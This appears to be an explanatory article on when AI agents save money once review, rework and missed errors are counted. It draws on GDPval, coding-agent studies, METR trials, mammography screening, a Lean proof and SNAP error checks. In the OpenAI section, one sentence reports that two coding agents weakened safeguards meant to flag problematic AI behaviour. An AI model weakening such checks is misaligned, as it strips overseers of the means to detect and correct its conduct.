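GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than an expert when nobody checked its work, but only 1.18 times cheaper after including review and rework. GPT-4o cost even less to run, but using it made the work more expensive because its success rate was well below the break-even rate of about 24%. The break-even rate is the cost of review ($86) plus a small running cost, divided by the cost of having an expert do the task ($361).

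Repeated attempts helped the models above 24% and hurt the one below it, since every new attempt requires another $86 review. The calculation assumes that a model that failed once has the same chance of succeeding the next time. That is too pessimistic if the expert improves the instructions after each failure, as Patwardhan and colleagues point out, but too optimistic if the model fails on the same tasks every time.

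The definition of success is strict. New graders reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing work and rated only about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. Most of the rest was usable, and in 23% of cases the new graders preferred GPT-5's version. If the firm accepted any work not rated bad or catastrophic, GPT-5's success rate would be roughly 82%, and a task would cost about $151, less than half the expert's cost.

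The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every failure. The graders who supplied the review times could compare the model's work with a professional's finished version, which a real reviewer wouldn't have. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, the cost of reviewing people's work, and the chance that people's work is also poor. About 3% of GPT-5's failures were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. If reviewers missed one in five of these, an average loss of around $15,000 each would cancel the $54 that GPT-5 saved per task.

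### Cost-of-pass

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler measure, the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. If an attempt costs $4 and succeeds 70% of the time, a correct answer costs $5.71 on average ($4 ÷ 0.7). The measure assumes that the user can keep trying and can recognize a correct answer for free.

Cost-of-pass works well when a program can check the answer, but it can mislead when a person has to. In the customs example, the agent's cost-of-pass is $5.71 and the retry method's is $1.47, so the retry method appears to cost about a quarter as much. Under the full formula, the agent is slightly cheaper, at $83.00 against $83.60, because its extra successes save more on redone work and missed errors than they cost in computing. Cost-of-pass also makes the saving over the clerk look like 94% or more, when it is about 17%.

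Erol and colleagues tested ten models on arithmetic, mathematics and knowledge questions. For each question, they took the cheaper of the model's cost-of-pass and the cost of hiring an expert. On AIME, a mathematics contest, the average was $15.33 per problem with the small model Llama-3.1-8B and $2.85 with OpenAI's o1. o1 cost far more per word, but it solved more problems that would otherwise have gone to the expert. A user with a new problem would probably save less, because nobody would know in advance which models could solve it. The calculation also assumes that experts are nearly always right.

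Taking a majority vote among three or four answers never lowered the cost per correct answer on any of the six question sets. Three answers cost three times as much as one, and accuracy can rarely triple. Voting could still be worthwhile for the wholesaler. Running the agent three times would add $8 per shipment, and each percentage point of success is worth $1.80, so voting would pay for itself if it raised the success rate by 4.5 points. Spending heavily on a small gain in accuracy can make sense when review and errors cost much more than computing.

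### Comparing spending by agents and people

The cost formula treats each task as a success or a failure, but much office work varies in quality, and spending more usually improves it. METR has measures that account for this by comparing the quality an agent reaches at each level of spending with the quality a person reaches.

Suppose an agent with a $10 budget writes a market report as good as one a person would write for $60, and with $40 it writes one as good as a person's $75 report. The agent saves $50 at the smaller budget and $35 at the larger one. Its "expenditure saving" is the largest saving at any budget, so it is $50 if no other budget saves more. Another measure is the ratio of the person's cost to the agent's for the same quality, which is six at the lower quality. The "expenditure horizon", which METR introduced in July 2026, is the largest budget at which the agent does at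 least as well as a person with the same money. If people overtake the agent at $90, its expenditure horizon is $90.

These measures are complete only if they include all the costs. If someone has to spend $25 checking the $10 report, the saving falls from $50 to $25. An average quality score also hides rare, expensive errors unless the evaluator subtracts their cost. If a single call to a model could produce the same report for $12, the agent would save only $2, however much a person would cost.

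### Recent scores

In the GDPval paper, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's work 47.6% of the time. By April 2026, OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5. Both figures include ties, unlike the 39.0% in the cost calculation. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard gives results with and without ties counted as successes. OpenAI did not include a GDPval score in its table of professional tests when it launched GPT-6 Astra later that year.

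If review still cost $86 and caught every failure, a success rate of 84.9% would lower the cost of a GDPval task to about $141 plus computing, with review making up more than half of the $141. Even a model that never failed would cost $86 a task as long as someone checked all its work, so further savings would have to come mostly from cheaper or less frequent review.

The firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test on newer models, including some released in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 leads its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with a rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the order of the three is uncertain. The ratings come from comparing models' work in pairs and, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, are set relative to a DeepSeek model rated 1600. They show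 which model does better work, but p can't be calculated from them, because even the best model may produce work that nobody can use. The published cost per task covers only tokens.

Other tests give something closer to a success rate. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a top score of 75.5%, by Claude Sonnet 5.5, on multi-hour tasks in investment banking, law and consulting. That is above the 61% needed in the customs example, though a law firm would have very different costs. In November, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported that the best model scored 12% on harder work, such as chip design and biology.

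A 12% success rate could be high enough for expensive work. Suppose a specialist charges $5,000 for a job, and an agent's attempt and its review cost $400 together. With perfect review, the agent would break even at a success rate of 8%. But if the reviewer missed one failure in ten, and each missed failure cost $20,000, using the agent at a 12% success rate would cost $6,120 per job, and the firm should hire the specialist.

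## Coding agents: from code written to software shipped

Software teams log nearly every step of their work, so researchers can follow an agent's gains from written code to released software. A developer saves a group of related edits as a "commit". When the change is ready, the developer opens a pull request. Another developer reviews it, perhaps asks for revisions, and merges it into the main version of the project. Later, the team packages the merged changes into a release that people can install.

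Writing code faster doesn't guarantee more releases. In an invented example, a team opens 100 pull requests a week, and 20 of them need one revision and a second review. That makes 120 reviews a week, which is all the reviewers have time for. The team then adopts a coding agent and opens 130 pull requests a week, but 40% of them now need a revision, so reviewing them all would take 182 reviews. With time for only 120, the reviewers finish about 86 pull requests a week, and the team merges 14% fewer than before despite opening 30% more.

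### Developers on GitHub

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for hosting software projects, as they adopted three kinds of AI tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, edit files while the developer watches and approves. Autonomous agents take an assignment, work alone and return a pull request.

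Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active at the same time of year, one year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison group, since many of them probably used AI privately. With this design, anything else that changed between the two years could look like an effect of AI, although the two groups' activity moved in parallel before adoption.

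The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Some totals differ slightly from the sum of the columns because of rounding.

| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
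| Releases | 10% | 20% | No estimate | 30% |

The gain is smaller in commits than in lines of code, perhaps partly because agents write longer code. But it keeps shrinking after that stage, with commits increasing by 179% and releases by only 30%.

The totals add up separate estimates for people who adopted different tools in different years, so they don't describe any one group of developers. The 20% rise in releases from interactive agents is a better figure for judging agents than the 30% total, because the other ten points come from autocomplete, a simpler tool that developers could use instead.

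A company's total commits will also probably rise by less than the table shows. Demirer and colleagues averaged each developer's percentage change, which gives an occasional contributor as much weight as a full-time one. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter, who write most of the code.

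The release figures cover only about 14,000 of the 121,000 developers in the analysis of interactive agents, because a percentage change can't be calculated for developers who had no releases before adoption. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code and by about 1% or less among those who adopted GitHub's interactive agent or OpenAI's Codex. It isn't possible to tell from the data whether this difference came from the tools or from the developers who used them.

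Developers may adopt a new tool just as a busy period begins, which would make any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same comparison on two non-AI tools. One of them, Docker, which packages software to run the same way on different computers, was associated with a lasting 23% rise in commits. Even if that entire rise were due to bias, most of the 109% rise for interactive agents would remain.

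The data also cover only public projects, and public activity revealed only about a quarter of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agent. The study has no direct measure of quality. Release counts don't measure the size of each release, so a team that keeps releasing once a month but doubles the number of new features in each release would show no gain.

App store data give a rough idea of whether people use the extra software. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Android apps and Chrome extensions increased too, but the total use of each month's new releases in their first three months did not. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not find them. These figures exclude software that companies write for their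 own use, some of which could be valuable.

### Why ten times the code is hardly better than three times

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The "elasticity of substitution" measures how easily extra code can make up for scarce human time. At an elasticity of zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, like frames and wheels for bicycles, so extra code is useless without more human time.

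Suppose the previous stage produces A times as much as before and human effort stays the same. The next stage's output is then multiplied by

(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity, which Demirer and colleagues estimate at 0.25, so ρ is −3. They estimate θ (theta) at 0.75, so a 1% increase at one stage initially raises output at the next by 0.75%. The following table compares their elasticity with an elasticity of 1, keeping θ the same.

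| Output of the previous stage | Gain at the next stage, elasticity 0.25 | Gain at the next stage, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 43% | 68% |
| 3 times as much | 53% | 128% |
| 10 times as much | 59% | 462% |
| Unlimited | 59% | Unlimited |

At 0.25, doubling or tripling the amount of code brings nearly all of the possible benefit. After that, people have no time to do anything with the additional code.

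The loss repeats at every stage. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, from which the formula predicts increases of 54% in files changed (51% measured), 30% in commits (36% measured), 19% in pull requests (11% measured), 13% in projects (14% measured) and 9% in releases (10% measured). The fit is close, but Demirer and colleagues chose two parameters to match five numbers and assumed that every stage works the same way. They call the result suggestive, and 0.25 is best read as "well below 1".

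The model is less accurate for agents, and it underestimates their effect on releases. If interactive agents helped only with writing code, it would predict about 9% more releases, but the actual increase was 20%. Agents probably help at later stages too, for instance by summarizing changes for reviewers. The gap between the increase in code and the increase in releases could narrow as agents take on more of this later work. The developers in the study adopted their tools by the end of 2025, and the gains from Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model that November.

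### Companies and their reviewers

Much public code comes from hobbyists and volunteers, so evidence from companies is useful too. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. They compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all, assuming that all the firms would otherwise have followed similar paths.

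Chen and Stratton measure finished work by the number of "issues" resolved. An issue is an item on a team's list of jobs, such as a bug to fix or a feature to add, and it counts as resolved once the code is in use. This is closer to what a company wants than a count of commits. The count could be misleading if AI led teams to take on bigger issues, but they found no sign of that when they predicted how long each issue would take.

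The results have changed as the data have grown. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a 14 November version of the paper with five more months of data.

| Effect of adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Last month of data | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
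| Issues resolved | No significant change | +14%, borderline significance |

Jellyfish reported, based on an early version, that companies were not shipping significantly more features. The August version ruled out an increase of more than 12%, but the newer estimate is above that. Agents may have improved or firms may have learned to use them, but the set of firms also changed. The claim that agents increase the amount of code written but not output is now out of date, though evidence for a rise in output is still limited.

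In the November version, the time from opening a pull request to its approval rose by 56%. Pull requests waited 60% longer for a reviewer, reviews took 59% longer, and reviewers left 39% more comments per change. In the August version, more changes also needed revision. These firms resemble the invented team at the start of this section, except that they still came out slightly ahead.

Chen and Stratton estimate that firms' coding labour fell by 23% and their review labour rose by 43%. Because these percentages have different bases, the rise in review could still be fewer hours than the fall in coding. If an engineer used to code for 20 hours a week and review for five, coding would fall by about four and a half hours and review would rise by about two. Combined time would rise only if coding had taken less than about twice as long as review.

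Firms can't easily fix the shortage by hiring reviewers. In 83% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, and a new hire would need time to learn it. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, output rises 58% by 2031 if review continues to improve at its current pace, but 341% if review speeds up as fast as coding. These five-year projections depend heavily on the model, but the difference between them shows how much output could depend on the speed of review.

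Faster review is useful only if it still catches mistakes. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer, which suggests that reviewers were catching most of the extra problems. Woodruff points out that the paper has no data on outages and that firms which pay to analyse their engineering may be more disciplined than most.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company's move to AI coding, found that the load on each reviewer roughly doubled and automated review overtook human review. The share of changes that developers later reversed held steady, but developers reverse only the mistakes they notice. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of a large multinational, found that AI cleared up small faults and let reviewers concentrate on design, but also gave them more to review and led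 to shallower reviews.

Chen and Stratton found much smaller gains in code than Demirer and colleagues did, mainly because the two studies measured different things. Demirer and colleagues looked at individuals who had started using a tool, whereas Chen and Stratton looked at whole firms, including engineers who didn't use the tool their employer had bought. Stricter reviews in commercial projects may also explain some of the difference. In both studies, though, the amount of finished software grew much less than the amount of code.

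Even in late 2026, a lot of work seems to be waiting to ship. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports on 22 million automated software checks from August. Activity on unfinished features was up 40% since the first quarter, and code was passing its checks more often, but most teams were not delivering software correspondingly faster. Confident Commit is a newsletter from CircleCI, which sells the system that runs these checks and so benefits when companies worry about them.

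### METR's timed trials

A randomized trial avoids the problem that keen or busy developers adopt AI first. In METR's early-2025 trial, mentioned earlier, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%) but thought it had made them faster.

The developers' mistake about their own speed is understandable. Someone who watches an agent write an hour's worth of code in two minutes may remember those two minutes better than the time spent writing prompts, waiting and fixing the result.

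The 19% figure is out of date because the tools have improved a great deal. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

METR doesn't trust these estimates, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

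An invented example shows how much the choice of tasks could matter. A developer has eight ordinary tasks that each take ten hours by hand and 9.6 with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks to the trial, the measured saving is 4%. Over all ten tasks, the saving is 33%. But the larger figure may overstate what AI is worth, because the developer might not have done the other two tasks without AI.

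Some developers also didn't finish tasks they had been assigned to do without AI, and others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to count. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. Bowley (2026) notes in *METR's developer productivity research* that posts presenting the result as an 18% productivity boost are wrong.

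An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a 20% speedup after filling in the missing tasks and developers. Its assumptions deliberately favour AI, so the figure indicates how much selection might have hidden rather than giving a best estimate. METR is now considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials that assign each developer to use AI for everything or nothing. The second design would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

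### Code that passes its tests

Many benchmarks judge an agent's code by running automated tests. The software's maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects.

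Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, and METR scored agents relative to that figure, so an agent with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the original problem.

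Many of the rejected changes needed more than tidying up. Even when METR counted as a success any change that was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, the agents' scores were about half their scores on the automated tests.

Agents got only one attempt, which made the test harder for them, since a human developer would normally revise a change after feedback. But maintainers made it easier by ignoring missing tests. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. METR did not measure how long the rejected changes would take to repair, which a company would need to know to work out the cost.

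As with the customs forms, an agent whose work is rejected half the time can still save time if review is quick. Suppose a maintainer would need an hour to fix a problem from scratch and takes ten minutes to review an agent's attempt. If half the attempts fail and the maintainer then starts from scratch, the average is 40 minutes per problem, a saving of a third before computing costs. If review took 30 minutes, there would be no saving. Short reviews are plausible for these tasks because the average human fix changed only about 17 lines. The changes in METR's earlier comparison averaged over 500 lines and would take much longer to check.

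### Costs in each study

None of these studies calculates a full net gain. Their main results reflect different costs, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

| Study | Costs that the main result reflects | Costs that it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | The developer's own time | Computing, other people's reviews, bugs after release |
| Chen and Stratton | Engineers' time across the firm, including review | Computing, outages |
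| METR's trials | The developer's time on each task, including prompting and corrections | Computing, other people's time, differences in quality |
| METR's study of maintainers | Rejection by a reviewer | Computing, repair time, errors that the maintainer missed |

Chen and Stratton's result comes closest to measuring a net gain. When a firm's engineers spend more time on review, they have less time for other work, so the number of issues they resolve already reflects review time. Subtracting review hours from the 14% increase would count them twice. The releases that Demirer and colleagues count don't reflect review time in the same way, because someone else often reviews an open-source developer's code, and that reviewer's own work may suffer.

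If the 14% estimate is right and a firm keeps the same staff, agents are worth using as long as computing and any additional failures cost less than the extra output is worth. For an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, the extra output would be worth about $27,000 a year, assuming an additional resolved issue is worth what the firm used to pay for one. But the 14% estimate is only borderline significant, so the true figure could be close to zero.

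## Work in which the gain survives the cost of checking

When agents write software, people must review the extra code, and much of the gain disappears before anything ships. Checking reduces the gain less when a machine can do it, or when people already checked the work before AI was introduced. Of the four cases below, only OpenAI's is plainly about agents. The breast screening and food assistance systems are narrower and don't choose their own actions, but the same costing method applies to them.

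| Work | Kind of AI | Alternative | Who checks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Software that scores X-ray images | Two radiologists | One or two radiologists | Randomized trial |
| Mathematical proof | Claude, working with a mathematician | Mathematicians without AI | A proof checker, and people who read the theorem's statement | One published proof |
| AI research at OpenAI | Coding agents | Researchers doing the tasks themselves | Researchers | The company's estimates |
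| Food assistance | A language model that flags likely errors | Staff guided by risk scores | Staff | Simulation |

### Breast screening

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists spot possible cancers. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*).

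*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. Radiologists therefore did about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, a reduction of 45%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a measured reduction of 44.2%.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
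| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Cancers that appear between screenings are the trial's closest equivalent to errors that got past review. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (the 95% interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more). Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI would not raise the number by more than 20%, and the result only just meets that standard. The trial is therefore good evidence that using AI did not greatly increase these cancers, but only weak evidence that it reduced them.

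The higher detection rate is also a little less impressive than it looks. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.2 fewer appeared afterwards. Most of the additional cancers would probably not have appeared before the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. About two thirds of the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% would have occurred even if the number of later cancers had stayed the same. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, argues that the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but only longer follow-up can show how many of these women avoided serious illness.

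The AI required no additional reviewer, since at least one radiologist would have read each mammogram anyway. But costs probably fell by less than the 44% cut in readings, because the examinations that still get two readers are the suspicious ones, which probably take longer, and the clinic has to pay for the software.

Suppose a reading costs $8 and recalling a woman for more tests costs $400 (both figures are invented). The trial's workload reduction would save about $7 per woman. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis in which radiologists recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without it, a difference that would add 80 cents per woman. The clinic would then save money only if the software cost less than about $6.30 per woman, before counting the treatment of additional cancers.

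The trial did not test a cheaper alternative, having one radiologist read every mammogram without AI. That would halve the readings and require no software, though it might miss more cancers. The best evidence on single reading comes from South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a study there in which AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, with no significant change in recalls. AI therefore seems to help a single reader too, but a clinic that already uses single reading has no second reading to save, so the software only adds to its costs and is worth buying only if it helps find enough additional cancers.

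### Mathematical proof

A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean checks that every step follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule. For example, given a = b and b = c, it will accept a = c but not a = −c. The check is mechanical, so the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every point where a certain function equals zero lies on a single line, apart from a known set of exceptions. The function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

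The proof is 17 million lines long. A person checking one line every ten seconds would need about 30 working years to read it once. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads, and another took about 28 minutes on 80. At an assumed price of five cents per thread-hour, the first check cost about 17 cents and the second less than $2.

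A checker could have a fault, so people ran several, written independently in different programming languages. Two of them have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The communities also ran the checks on an exported copy that contained no working code, in case the original files held something malicious. They certified the proof as correct within a day of the release.

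People still had to confirm that the theorem was the right one, because a checker will accept any valid proof, even of a meaningless statement. For example, any claim about "every even prime number greater than 2" can be proved, because there are no such numbers. For the Riemann hypothesis, most of this work was already done. Experts had examined a short statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

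Alpöge's release also proves results about related functions, and their statements were new. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* checks these statements clause by clause and shows that in two of them, a strict inequality excludes genuine zeros that lie off the line. Changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" would have made those two statements false. Someone has to read such details, which is manageable for about twenty lines but not for 17 million.

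Checking a proof also doesn't explain it. The Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to spend time working out the proof's new ideas. Anyone who wants to use those ideas elsewhere needs to do this work, but it isn't necessary just to know that the hypothesis is true.

A proof written in ordinary mathematical language takes much more work to check than a formal one. OpenAI released a set of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October, many of them with formal versions. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A proof checker rejects a step with a wrong sign at once, whereas a human reader has to notice the error and may first have to understand the surrounding argument.

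An agent doesn't have to succeed as often when checking its work is nearly free. If a program catches every failed proof for a few cents, the agent can fail thousands of times without adding human labour. The remaining cost is mostly computing, which can still be very expensive, plus the time of the mathematician who directs the work. The usual comparison with a cheap alternative hardly applies to the Riemann hypothesis, because no alternative had produced a proof in more than 160 years.

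### AI research at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers delegate many tasks to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's estimates of how often the agents finish tasks without human help.

| Task | Success rate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% | August to mid-October |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% | August to mid-October |
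| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 46% (23% in March) | October |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 35% (13% in March) | October |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise since March may partly reflect better choices.

Suppose one of these tasks would take a researcher three hours, and the researcher notices every failure and then does the task by hand. By the break-even formula, an agent with a 79% success rate saves money if running, instructing and checking it costs less than about two hours and twenty minutes of the researcher's time. At a 25% success rate, the limit is 45 minutes, which may be enough for code that serves models, because a failed attempt often crashes or runs too slowly.

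The 79% for monitoring is harder to judge. A short script that costs almost nothing to run can send an alert when a model's training error suddenly rises. If it would catch most of the same problems, the agents add little. The consequences of failure also matter, because a monitor that misses a fault could waste days of computing.

At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of computing a day in October, and those of a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. The company's own computing costs may be lower. These figures exclude the time researchers spend writing instructions, stepping in, reading results and repairing bad work, as well as the cost of mistakes nobody notices.

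Some of that human work is probably substantial. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* covers an earlier OpenAI report, from September, in which more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The Rundown AI reports that researchers interviewed for the November study complained of "AI slop" and criticized the agents' research judgement. Rare errors could also be harmful. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

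Whether $2,400 a day is worth paying depends on whose time the agents save. If a researcher costs OpenAI $1 million a year for 1,600 working hours (an invented figure), an hour costs $625, and the agents have to save just under four hours a day to cover their computing costs. If the researcher also spends two hours a day supervising them, they have to save nearly six. For an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, or $125 an hour, the agents would have to save more than 19 hours a day before counting any supervision, so OpenAI's spending is a poor guide for an ordinary software firm.

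At OpenAI, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, so saving six hours a day seems possible, though some of that running time produces nothing useful. The researchers seem to think the agents are worth having. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Since these people check the agents' work themselves, their answers should account for that effort. Still, the question was hypothetical, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

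Results from a whole laboratory would be better evidence, because they reflect the hours staff spend checking. The Rundown AI describes a METR assessment of Anthropic, whose models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But the assessment had no control group, and Anthropic withheld from publication much of the evidence that METR found most informative. A net gain looks likely at OpenAI, but its size is unknown.

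### Food assistance payments

American states will soon have a strong reason to reduce errors in SNAP, the food-aid programme. From October 2027, any state that pays at least 6% of benefit money in error will have to cover part of the cost of benefits, starting at 5%. For some states, this would be hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* uses real records of past errors to simulate three ways of checking cases before payment. With risk scores, a statistical model picks out the cases most likely to contain an error, and staff search them. With AI flags, a language model reads every case file and points to specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a pay stub. In the combined method, staff check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

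This study uses assumed rates of AI and staff accuracy, and nobody ran a language model on case files for it. It assumes that AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file and that staff would correct 80% of the real errors they were shown, so staff would fix 64% of visible errors if they checked every flag. It also assumes that 80% of the flags would be real errors. A flag takes five minutes to check. An ordinary search takes ten minutes for each part of a case, such as earned income, and has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there.

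Twenty-six states and Washington, D.C., started at or above the 6% threshold. AI flags alone brought 19 of these 27 jurisdictions below it, risk scores brought 25, and the combined method brought 26. AI flags alone did worst because AI can't flag a job that the applicant never mentioned. Where risk scores and the combined method both succeeded, risk scores typically cost about seven times as much.

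The next table shows how many of the 27 fell below the threshold when the success rates changed.

| Rate changed | Method | At 60% | At 80% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible errors that AI flags | AI alone | 17 | 19 | 21 |
| | Combined | 25 | 26 | 27 |
| Flagged errors that staff correct | AI alone | 17 | 19 | 21 |
| | Combined | 24 | 26 | 27 |

The combined method still performs well because staff also search for errors that AI misses. Its cost advantage depends more on the assumptions about human work.

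| Assumption | Cost of risk scores compared with the combined method |
|---|---|
| Main assumptions | About 7 times |
| A flag takes 10 minutes to check, not 5 | 4.2 times |
| An ordinary search takes 5 minutes, not 10 | 3.5 times |
| An ordinary search succeeds 80% of the time, not 50% | 2.8 times |
| Risk scores identify exactly which cases contain errors | 3.0 times |

Ten minutes may be too high an estimate for each search. In a case study the paper cites, experienced staff checked both earned and unearned income in less than five minutes, or under two and a half minutes for each. The cost ratio falls in proportion to search time, so at two and a half minutes it would probably be a little under two. The AI's advantage could therefore be much smaller than sevenfold. It would be larger if quick searches found fewer errors or if checking a flag also took less than five minutes, and either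 is possible.

The simulation also fixes the share of flags that identify real errors at 80%. If that share were 40%, staff would have to check twice as many flags to find the same errors, which would cost about as much as doubling the time per flag. At 20%, checking would cost four times as much as in the main simulation. False flags could also delay payments or lead staff to ask families for unnecessary documents.

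The costs cover reviewers' time but not building the system, running it on every case or correcting the errors it finds. States could probably afford these extra costs because the penalties are so large, but such penalties would also justify paying for risk-score reviews. A state choosing between the two should first test the AI on a sample of old cases whose errors auditors have already found, which would replace the most important assumptions with measurements.

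### Conditions under which gains survive

Checking that is automatic or takes little effort helps most when it is also reliable, as with a proof checker. Software tests take almost as little effort, but code can pass them and still be unacceptable to its maintainers, so tests replace only part of a human review.

Human review costs little extra when it replaces review that someone already pays for. In the customs example, checking the agent's forms costs $25 per shipment, and after that cost the agent saves $17 compared with a clerk whose work nobody checks. If the wholesaler already paid a second clerk $25 to check the first one's forms, switching to the agent would add no review cost, and the agent would save $42.

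This works only if the amount of work to review stays about the same. The number of mammograms depends on how many women attend screening, and AI doesn't increase it. Coding agents increase the number of pull requests, so a team may need more reviewers. An AI system that flags errors can also create too much review work if it produces too many false flags.

The errors that checking misses can be serious, but they should do no more harm than the alternative's errors, unless the savings make up for the difference. Although a missed cancer is among the most serious errors, AI-supported screening is still acceptable on this count because two radiologists also miss cancers, and the trial compared the two rates directly. Missed errors matter less to a state running food assistance, which can avoid the penalty without finding them all, but they still hurt families who receive too little money.

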